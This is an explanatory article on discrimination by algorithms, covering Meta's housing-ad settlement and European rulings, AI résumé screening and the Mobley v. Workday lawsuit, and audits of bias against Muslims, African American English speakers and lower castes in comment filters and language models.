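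The federal government challenged how Facebook itself delivered adverts. The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, and in June 2022 the Justice Department sued its owner, Meta, and settled the same day. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed. According to the Justice Department, Meta also stopped using its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing adverts and built a Variance Reduction System to reduce racial and other disparities in their delivery. The settlement covered only housing, but ProPublica reported that Meta would apply the system to job and credit adverts too.

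The system compares two sets of proportions. One is each group's share of all the adverts that the target audience saw on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The other is the group's share of the views of this particular advert. The variance is

½ × Σ |share of all adverts − share of this advert|,

added up over the groups. If women account for 50% of the audience's views in general but 60% of this advert's, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men. The system then adjusts the bids to push the proportions back. The part that adjusts them doesn't receive any individual's sex or race, though Meta needs both to measure the variance. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and zip code, with the BISG method that lenders use. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% had to have a variance by sex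 below 10%, and 81% a variance by race below 10%.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical adverts, labelling one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. The adverts were for products such as golf and hair care, because Facebook can reject real housing adverts that lack the label. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the label and below 10% with it. The skew by sex was mostly small even without the label. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average of the labelled adverts, which makes the system look slightly more effective than it is. Even so, the label clearly changed who saw the hair advert, as Black users made up 60–65% of its audience without the label and 43–44% with it.

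This improvement had drawbacks for both advertisers and users. On average, adverts with the housing label reached 9.8% fewer people for the same budget, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair advert, both of the groups compared saw less of it. The researchers also tested an approach that splits an advert's budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

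Meta could also evade the settlement's targets, although the researchers didn't show that it did. Showing an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced, because the formula counts views rather than people. Large and small adverts also count equally, so in a sample of political adverts, exempting the largest 19% would have left 79% of all views outside the system.

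The repair may have achieved very little for job adverts. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as a job or credit advert, Black users still made up 55–60% of the audience, close to the figure with no label. The test covered a single product and measured only race, so it doesn't show how much the system reduces the skew by sex in real job adverts. But Meta had no binding targets for jobs or credit, and it may have applied the system more loosely there.

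The Justice Department says the agreement put the housing targets under court oversight until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since. Meta updated its help page *Special Ad Categories* a month before the oversight ended. The page still told American advertisers of financial products to label their campaigns, but a label doesn't show how strongly Meta adjusts delivery. The weak results for jobs and credit give reason to doubt that the system would work as well without enforceable targets.

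### The Dutch and French rulings

In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them on Facebook with neutral wording and pictures. Men made up 91% of the people who saw the adverts for mechanics, according to HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*. Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organization Bureau Clara Wichmann took the findings to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

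In February 2025 the institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary was indirectly discriminating by sex. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm to stop it showing adverts for "typically female professions" mainly to women. That makes Meta, which has the data, responsible for looking for the skew, rather than users, who can't see it.

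Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, said in an account of the hearing in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026) that Meta had accepted that the algorithm uses sex, along with age, interests and location, to decide who sees which advert. The complainants had also found differences by age, which the institute did not consider discriminatory.

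The French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion about sex on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make the delivery of job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. A Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to NDTV.

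## Résumé screening, from Amazon's model to the Workday lawsuit

People who answer a job advert often face another model, which scores or sorts applications before a recruiter reads them. Amazon developed an early one and then abandoned it. According to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*, Amazon trained the model on its own hiring data from a decade in which it had tended to hire men. As a result, the model favoured men and marked applicants down for signs that they were women, such as the name of an all-women college.

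The model was trained to match Amazon's past choices, so copying the preference for men made it better at predicting them. A developer can make such a model ignore the names of women's colleges, but it may use other words instead. A résumé contains hundreds of words, and sports, societies and turns of phrase can all hint at the writer's sex.

### Fourteen language models and 24,024 pairs

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to screen applicants without training it on their own past hires. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models from eight developers on this task. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name distinctive of Black Americans and the other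 a name distinctive of white Americans. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the applicant should get a phone interview. They also tested thirteen of the models on 48,048 pairs comparing men's and women's names.

The design follows field experiments in which economists sent fictitious applications to real employers. In the best known, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that applications with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 very large companies and found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points.

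The oldest language model in the audit, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, had a similar bias, passing white-coded names 2.12 points more often than Black-coded ones and men 1.92 points more often than women. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names and four showed no significant gap. Of the twelve later models tested on men's and women's names, ten favoured women and two showed no significant gap.

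The table gives the results for six of the models. Positive gaps favour white-coded names or men, and an asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant.

| Model | Only the white-coded name passed | Only the Black-coded name passed | Race gap, points | Sex gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
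| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14* | +0.11* |

Most pairs reveal nothing about bias, because both applicants got the same answer. The evidence lies in the pairs where the answers differed. If a model had no preference between the groups, these would split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

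χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

where b is the number of pairs in which only the white-coded name passed and c the number in which only the Black-coded name did. A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is (510 − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186. For GPT-5.4-mini it is about 0.6.

Testing fourteen models will sometimes produce a significant result by chance. After a correction for this, seven of the nine significant race gaps remain significant. The two that do not are those of Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, both about 0.4 points in favour of Black-coded names.

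GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or sex, but it gave different answers in 1,775 of the race pairs, compared with 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Gao and colleagues had set the models to give their single most likely answer, so most of these differences presumably came from the names. The differences favoured each racial group about equally often, but an individual applicant could still miss an interview they would have got under another name.

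### How large the gaps are

Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap in the 2022 field experiment, but a gap in points means little without the overall pass rate. GPT-3.5-turbo passed 91% of the profiles, so its adverse impact ratio for Black-coded names was about 0.98. In the 2004 experiment, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black-coded names and 9.7% of those with white-coded names, a ratio of about 0.67. A model that passes nine applicants in ten has little room to discriminate. An employer that wanted a shorter list would have to make the model stricter, which could change the gap.

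Only one result in the audit falls below 0.8, the ratio between two groups' selection rates that American regulators have treated as a warning sign. Claude 3 Haiku passed a quarter of the profiles, with a gap of 5.80 points in favor of women. This means it passed about 22% of men and 28% of women, so men's pass rate was 0.79 times women's.

### Did post-training reverse the bias?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust its behaviour in post-training, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Gao and colleagues suggest that learning to predict text gave models the familiar preference for white-coded names, that post-training pushed them past neutrality, and that better methods have since moved some of them back towards it. OpenAI's models fit this account, going from +2.12 points in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026.

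The evidence for the account is thin. It comes from a single 2023 model, and later models differ from that one in training text and size as well as post-training. Two of Meta's 2024 models had very different race gaps, 3.01 points in the smaller one and an insignificant 0.16 in the larger. Researchers could test the account directly by comparing the same model before and after post-training, if its developer has published both versions.

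Gao and colleagues also argue that the race and sex gaps move together across models, as they would if one adjustment had caused both. In their published figures, the correlation across the thirteen models is about 0.3, but it drops to roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku favors women by far the most but has no significant race gap, while Llama-3.1-8B favors Black-coded names the most and women only modestly. The audit still shows that the direction of bias can differ between models, so an employer can't assume that a language model is biased in the same way as the average recruiter.

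The test is less informative about how the models would behave in an actual hiring system. The researchers gave them the employer's name, the job title, the place and the date, but no description of the work. All the jobs were entry-level. The models answered in one word, and GPT-5.4-mini's step-by-step reasoning was switched off. Only the applicants' names differed, so the test could not show whether the models respond to a mention of a historically Black college or a women's sports team. Small changes in set-up may also affect the results considerably. GPT-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, passed 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the sex test, and the paper does not explain the difference. In other experiments, bias has returned when prompts became more realistic.

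### Four million applications to one vendor

Data on how screening models treat real applicants are scarce because vendors seldom share them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data obtained from pymetrics, a company whose models screened applicants for 156 mostly large employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data-sharing agreement, pymetrics could not edit or block the research.

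Pymetrics screens applicants with 12 or 16 short online games instead of résumés. The games measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and speed of thought. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database by how they play. Pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5, which is about 58% of them for the average position. Employers usually reject the rest without human review.

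This label records whether someone plays the games like the people who already have the job. That may partly reflect ability, but Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well anyone performed at work, so they couldn't check. The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before an employer uses it.

Across all applications with a known race, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest adverse impact ratio was 0.90, well above 0.8 and in agreement with the company's own earlier analysis. But pooling the positions can hide large gaps. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The model for one job recommends 80 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black ones, and the model for the other does the reverse. The ratio is 0.5 for each job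 but 1 when the jobs are pooled.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, and counted it as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. After correcting for the number of tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. The figure for white applicants was 0.5%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended these applicants at the rate of the most favoured group, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have gone forward.

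These counts are probably too low, because only about 40% of applicants stated their race and the researchers left out any position where fewer than 30 people from the group in question had done so. The study doesn't explain why the company's own checks didn't catch the gaps. One possibility is that the people who applied for a position differed from those on whom pymetrics had tested its model, a problem that may also have made Amsterdam's reweighting fail. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well, which a court would want to know.

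New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and its guidance lets a vendor pool data from many employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's worked example appears to merge all the data. An audit of pymetrics that merged the data this way would have found nothing wrong.

### Rejected everywhere

When many employers use the same vendor, an applicant rejected by one may have less chance with the others than if each judged independently. Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for every new application, so one bad session can affect nearly a year of job hunting. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, and an applicant who failed at one was certain to fail at the other.

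Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every model had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figure would be about 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues made a more exact comparison using each position's actual rejection rate. For every number of applications, more people got no recommendation than independent decisions would produce.

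Any competent screening would produce some excess. A person with weak skills will do badly with many employers even if each uses its own method, and the study has no independent measure of applicants' quality. The researchers point out that in the 2022 field experiment, where the 108 companies did not share one vendor, rejections by different employers looked independent. But the economists had designed those résumés to be about equally attractive, which removed the differences in quality that would lead real employers to agree. This weakens the contrast as evidence that sharing a vendor causes the excess.

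A simulation suggests how much applying for more jobs could help rejected applicants. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 people with 495 of its models, whether or not they had applied for those jobs. At least 52 models recommended each person, although a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter. When the researchers limited each person to a random sample of jobs that similar applicants had tried, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

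These results cover one company that screens applicants with games, and software that reads résumés may behave differently. Also, most of the people in the data applied through pymetrics only once.

### Mobley v. Workday

The complaint against Workday, whose software many employers use to receive and process applications, alleges that the company's screening tools integrate pymetrics. Workday told the court that the product in question only connects employers to other companies' AI features. The pymetrics study is therefore not evidence about Workday's own tools.

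Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over 40, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and got none of them. His résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Four other applicants over 40 later joined him. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the five said they had submitted more than 3,000 applications in total, with some rejections arriving within minutes or in the middle of the night.

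A rejection that arrives at night suggests that software sent it, but doesn't show why the applicant was rejected. The employer might have set the system to reject everyone without a required licence. To show disparate impact, the plaintiffs need evidence that a particular tool passes fewer people from a protected group and that the tool causes the difference.

The parties first disputed whether applicants could sue a software vendor, since US employment law applies mainly to employers. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint because Mobley had not shown that Workday counted as an employment agency. After he amended it, she let the case proceed in July on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. According to the law firm Proskauer, she found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional role of rejecting applicants or advancing them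 to an interview.

Workday had compared its product to a spreadsheet. Lin replied that a spreadsheet doesn't take part in hiring decisions, while Workday's software allegedly does, according to O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?*. She also worried that if vendors couldn't be held liable, employers could delegate discriminatory screening to outside software and leave applicants with little recourse. Under the ruling, a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the complaint's allegations are proven. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claim to proceed.

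The EEOC had supported Mobley at that stage. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the agency cited its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, which it later deleted. The federal government has since retreated from disparate impact more widely.

### From five applicants to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. It is open to applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's AI tools have allegedly denied a recommendation since September 2020. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) required only substantial allegations of a common policy. Its immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify others of the lawsuit.

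Workday objected that it doesn't recommend candidates. Lin pointed to the company's own description of a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She held that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. Workday also warned that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason not to notify people of the case. She later added Spotlight and Fetch, two features of a product called HiredScore, to the case, HR Dive reports.

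On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that applicants outside California can bring claims under that state's law, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also let proceed a claim that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

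### The evidence so far

Workday denies that its tools discriminate. It told Fortune (2025) that they compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer asked for and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". This approach is called fairness through unawareness, and it doesn't rule out disparate impact. A tool that never receives an applicant's health record can still lower the score of someone who spent two years out of work recovering from an illness. Evidence about Workday's tools would be needed to show whether they do this.

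The plaintiffs allege that the tools learn from employers' existing workforces and so reproduce their biases, as Amazon's model did. Workday disputes this and says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The plaintiffs can't examine the results because a judge ruled on 1 June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data, according to the case timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In January, Lin had questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could handle a class action and said the evidence indicated that they had been "asleep at the wheel".

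On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Citing a Workday witness, they said that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about 13 applications per offer, so rejection is the usual outcome for everyone. The figures show how many people a flaw in the software could affect, but they don't compare groups.

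Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings Workday made in response on 10 November. One opposes the proposed classes, which concern race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. It adds that two different companies built Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, trained them on different data, and left each customer to enable and configure them. If so, a gap produced by one feature at one employer may be weak evidence of gaps from other features or at other employers. The pymetrics results give this some support, since most positions showed no adverse impact and a minority showed a good deal.

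The other filing asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of them there is no evidence its AI scored them. It also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

The missing ages are a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who can't calculate a pass rate for people over 40 without knowing who is over 40. But missing data also can't show that older and younger applicants pass at the same rate. The plaintiffs might be able to estimate ages from graduation years on résumés, much as lenders guess race from surnames and addresses, though many older applicants leave those years out.

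Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that a run of rejections must have come from the AI. But it is weak evidence that the features are fair, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected wherever they applied.

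A better test would compare interview rates for older and younger applicants at employers with a feature switched on and at comparable employers without it. Suppose employers with the feature interview 20% of younger applicants and 12% of older ones, while those without it interview 20% and 18%. The adverse impact ratios would be 0.6 and 0.9, which would suggest that the feature is a cause. If both ratios were 0.6, the employers' own decisions would be a more likely explanation. Neither side has published such figures.

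Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Lin breaks up the age collective, its members will have to pursue their claims individually. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far have settled which claims the plaintiffs may bring and who may join them.

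## Religion, sexual orientation and dialect in comment filters and language models

Comment filters, which websites use to find abusive posts, have penalized the word "gay" much as Amazon's hiring model penalized the names of women's colleges. The word often appeared in insults in the comments the filters learned from. Researchers have found that language models, which learn from far more text, link Muslims with violence and associate speakers of African American English with crime and low-status jobs.

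### The word "gay" as evidence of abuse

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied a filter trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave the discussion. Early versions of the filter gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

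In the training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the researchers' test set were toxic. If the training data had the same share, Bayes' rule gives

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

A comment containing the word was therefore about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment, and the filter was trained on too few harmless uses to learn to tell an insult from a self-description. The link was weaker for "Muslim", which appeared in 0.2% of toxic comments and 0.1% of all comments.

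To measure the bias, the team put identity words into templates such as "I am a [word] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [word]". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Only the identity word changes within a template, so this is a paired test with many versions instead of two. The researchers then calculated

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|,

where FPR is the filter's false positive rate on all the sentences and FPRₜ is its rate on those containing the word t. If the filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless sentences overall, 40% of those with "gay" and 5% of those with "Canadian", these two words add 0.30 and 0.05 to the sum. A filter that made this mistake equally often for every word would score zero.

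To reduce this bias, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. The passages contained the worst-affected words, with enough for each word to bring its share of toxic examples down to the average. The measure of bias fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, and the filter recognized toxic comments about as well as before. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the harmless uses of these words. But most of the bias remained, and the method only helps with words that someone has thought to list.

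The harm depends on what a website does with the scores. If it removes every comment above a cut-off, people who write about being gay lose their posts, even though the filter is partly meant to protect them from abuse. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner and other comments later. Dixon and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit that also created Perspective API, a filter used by The New York Times and others. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, write that such filters often mistakenly censor people from marginalized groups who mention their identity. The template sentences and the sum of error rates cannot show how many posts these people have lost this way.

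Websites can now use general-purpose language models to label comments. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the same messages in standard English and in African American English. Eighteen of the models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. The bias against dialect has therefore persisted. It is less clear whether current filters still penalize words such as "gay", which this experiment did not test.

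### Violent stories about Muslims

In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had OpenAI's GPT-3 continue the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. Sixty-six of the continuations were violent, compared with 13–15% when the opening mentioned Christians. The weapons and settings varied, so GPT-3 was not just repeating a few headlines. The researchers also asked it to complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to", and 23% of the answers were about terrorism.

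The 66% figure is a rough measure. The researchers counted a continuation as violent if it contained any of a list of keywords, even as part of a longer word. The list included "shot" and "ax", so a joke about shots of vodka or a remark about tax would count. Such mistakes can happen with any religion and are unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points. But a violent continuation would count whether Muslims were the attackers or the victims, which could explain part of the gap.

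Abid and colleagues reduced the violence by putting a compliment, such as "Muslims are hard-working," before the opening. Across the 50 adjectives they tried, the share of violent completions fell to 46% on average, and with the six best it fell to 20%. "Hard-working" and "luxurious" worked well, apparently because they changed the subject, but "calm" made little difference.

OpenAI then retrained GPT-3 on human ratings to reduce harmful output and called the result InstructGPT. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) repeated the test on InstructGPT and checked by hand whether the text attributed the violence to the people in the opening. They found few violent continuations and only a weak bias against Muslims. But when they replaced the words for religious groups with names common in each religion, violence became several times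 as frequent, and the bias against Muslims was significant. ChatGPT, a later model, produced violence about as often as InstructGPT when the openings used names. When they used the word "Muslims", its bias was much stronger than InstructGPT's, though still weaker than GPT-3's.

Newer language models have been evaluated with different tests, so it is hard to say how far the association between Islam and violence has weakened. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that still found this association, and another that found models describing Islam more negatively than Hinduism.

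In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that a user had always belonged to one religion and felt drawn to another. They covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 groups and had another model score how encouraging each answer was. On average, the answers were about as supportive of joining Sunni or Shia Islam as of leaving it. They were more supportive of joining the Catholic Church than of leaving it, and more supportive of leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism or agnosticism than of joining them. Israelsen and colleagues don't call these differences bias, because a model may have good reasons to warn someone about a religion that demands a great deal of its members.

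The bias also depends on how a prompt indicates religion. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions about two people. The text gave too little information to answer, so the right answer was "unknown". Llama-3.1-8B declined to choose when the text called someone a Muslim or named him Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer when the text said that the person prayed five times a day. Across six characteristics, including religion, caste and age, the models with openly published weights showed more than six times as much bias with such hints as with explicit labels. Telling the models to avoid bias, or to reason step by step, did little to close the gap.

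### The same words in two dialects

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models judge people by their use of this dialect. It adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers.

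The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated versions in standard English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation changes "I be" to "I am". The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and recorded the model's probability for each adjective on a list as the next word. If the probability of "lazy" is 0.4% after the first version and 0.2% after the second, the model associates the word with African American English. The prompt never mentions race, and both versions have the same meaning, so the difference must come from the dialect. People who speak differently may also write about different things, so the team repeated the test with unrelated tweets in each dialect and got similar results.

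They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and also asked them directly about Black people. The table shows the five adjectives most strongly associated with each prompt for two of OpenAI's models.

| Model | Asked about Black people | Given text in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no training on human feedback | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
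| GPT-3.5, trained on human feedback | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the direct descriptions rose from −0.22 to 1.05 after training on human feedback. The descriptions based on dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not a significant difference. They were more negative than any that Americans had given of Black people in a series of studies going back to 1933.

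People who rate a model's answers during this training will mark down one that calls Black people lazy. But a rater who sees the model suggest a job as a cook to someone who writes in dialect has no reason to object, because the bias is visible only when that answer is compared with the one for the same text in standard English. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers remove the racism they know to look for but have taken no steps against this bias toward dialect speakers.

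Some steps in training may make the second kind worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research showing that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, often score text in African American English lower. It also cites research showing that automated quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of such text from training data. A filter that mistakes dialect for abuse can therefore also limit what later language models learn about the dialect.

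The contrast between direct and indirect descriptions doesn't hold for every model. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same method on other models and found that their direct descriptions of African Americans were negative too.

### Jobs and sentences

Hofmann and colleagues also had the models match the people who wrote the tweets to occupations. The jobs most strongly associated with standard English, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly require a degree, while those most strongly associated with African American English, such as cook, soldier and guard, do not. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of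 cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models simply mark down any informal or unusual writing. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against departures from standard English adequately explained the results.

The penalty in judgements about work has persisted in newer models. All 19 models Törnberg tested were less likely to call someone hireable when that person's introduction was in African American English, by an average of 30 percentage points. The gap for professional tone was wider, at 77 points, but it is weaker evidence of prejudice because the ratings could reflect employers' expectation of standard English. Sixteen of the models also gave lower ratings for intelligence, which is harder to defend. Törnberg used only 15 pairs of introductions, written for the experiment, so the exact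 size of the gaps may not carry over to real applications.

The evidence on crime is more limited. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) had Claude Haiku choose between janitor and software engineer as the job for the writers of 15 texts in each dialect. It chose janitor for 14 of the African American English texts and eight of the standard English texts. But when the researchers asked whether the writers were likely to get into trouble, Claude Haiku and two other models nearly always answered "unlikely" for both dialects. The test was small, and this question was much milder than whether to convict someone.

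Testing one text at a time may understate dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The gaps between dialects grew when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants, and grew further when the prompt named the dialects. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that naming Black people improved the descriptions. The results differ perhaps because developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about the names of dialects.

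Kondapally and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap by training a model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. The gap narrowed for some traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but not consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

### Caste and religion in India

Most research on bias in language models concerns race and sex. Caste, a hereditary ranking of social groups that still affects many people's lives in India, has had much less attention. Vedula and colleagues found that bias was most severe for caste, which their tests hinted at with details such as the sacred thread that Brahmins wear. Adding examples of good answers to the prompt reduced bias by 79% overall, but caste bias was still four times as high as bias for any other characteristic. Bias was lowest for sex, as one would expect if developers mostly fix the biases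 that researchers test for.

A model can also leave groups out. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, then compared the characters' religions and castes with census figures. Dominant groups were far more common in the stories than in the population. Asking for "another" or "a different" story sometimes helped, but a large bias remained.

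Seth and colleagues suggest that the model exaggerates imbalances in its training data. Suppose 80% of the wedding stories in that data are about Hindu weddings. A model that copied this proportion would write about other weddings in 20 of every 100 stories, while one that always chose the most likely option would never write about them. Adding more stories about minority weddings would not change the second model's output until they outnumbered the Hindu ones.

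*AMBEDKAR* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which are newer than GPT-4 Turbo, also favoured dominant castes. These studies use different methods, so comparing them can't show whether caste bias is growing or shrinking.

### Do associations predict decisions?

A model might associate a group with bad qualities in a fill-in-the-blank test and still treat the group's members fairly in real use. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were constructed, and courts do not sentence people based on a tweet. Seth and colleagues cite research showing that small changes to a template can lead to very different conclusions.

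Törnberg's results for names show that testing only a model's associations can wrongly predict discrimination in hiring. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black-coded names as less self-disciplined than people with white-coded names, and 18 rated them as less warm. Yet all 19 rated them as more hireable, by 3 points on average. For Arab-coded names the advantage was nearly 8 points, although most models also rated these people as lazier and less warm. Gao and colleagues audited hiring decisions and found a similar preference for Black-coded names in most recent models. For dialect, by contrast, the ratings for character and hireability were both lower.

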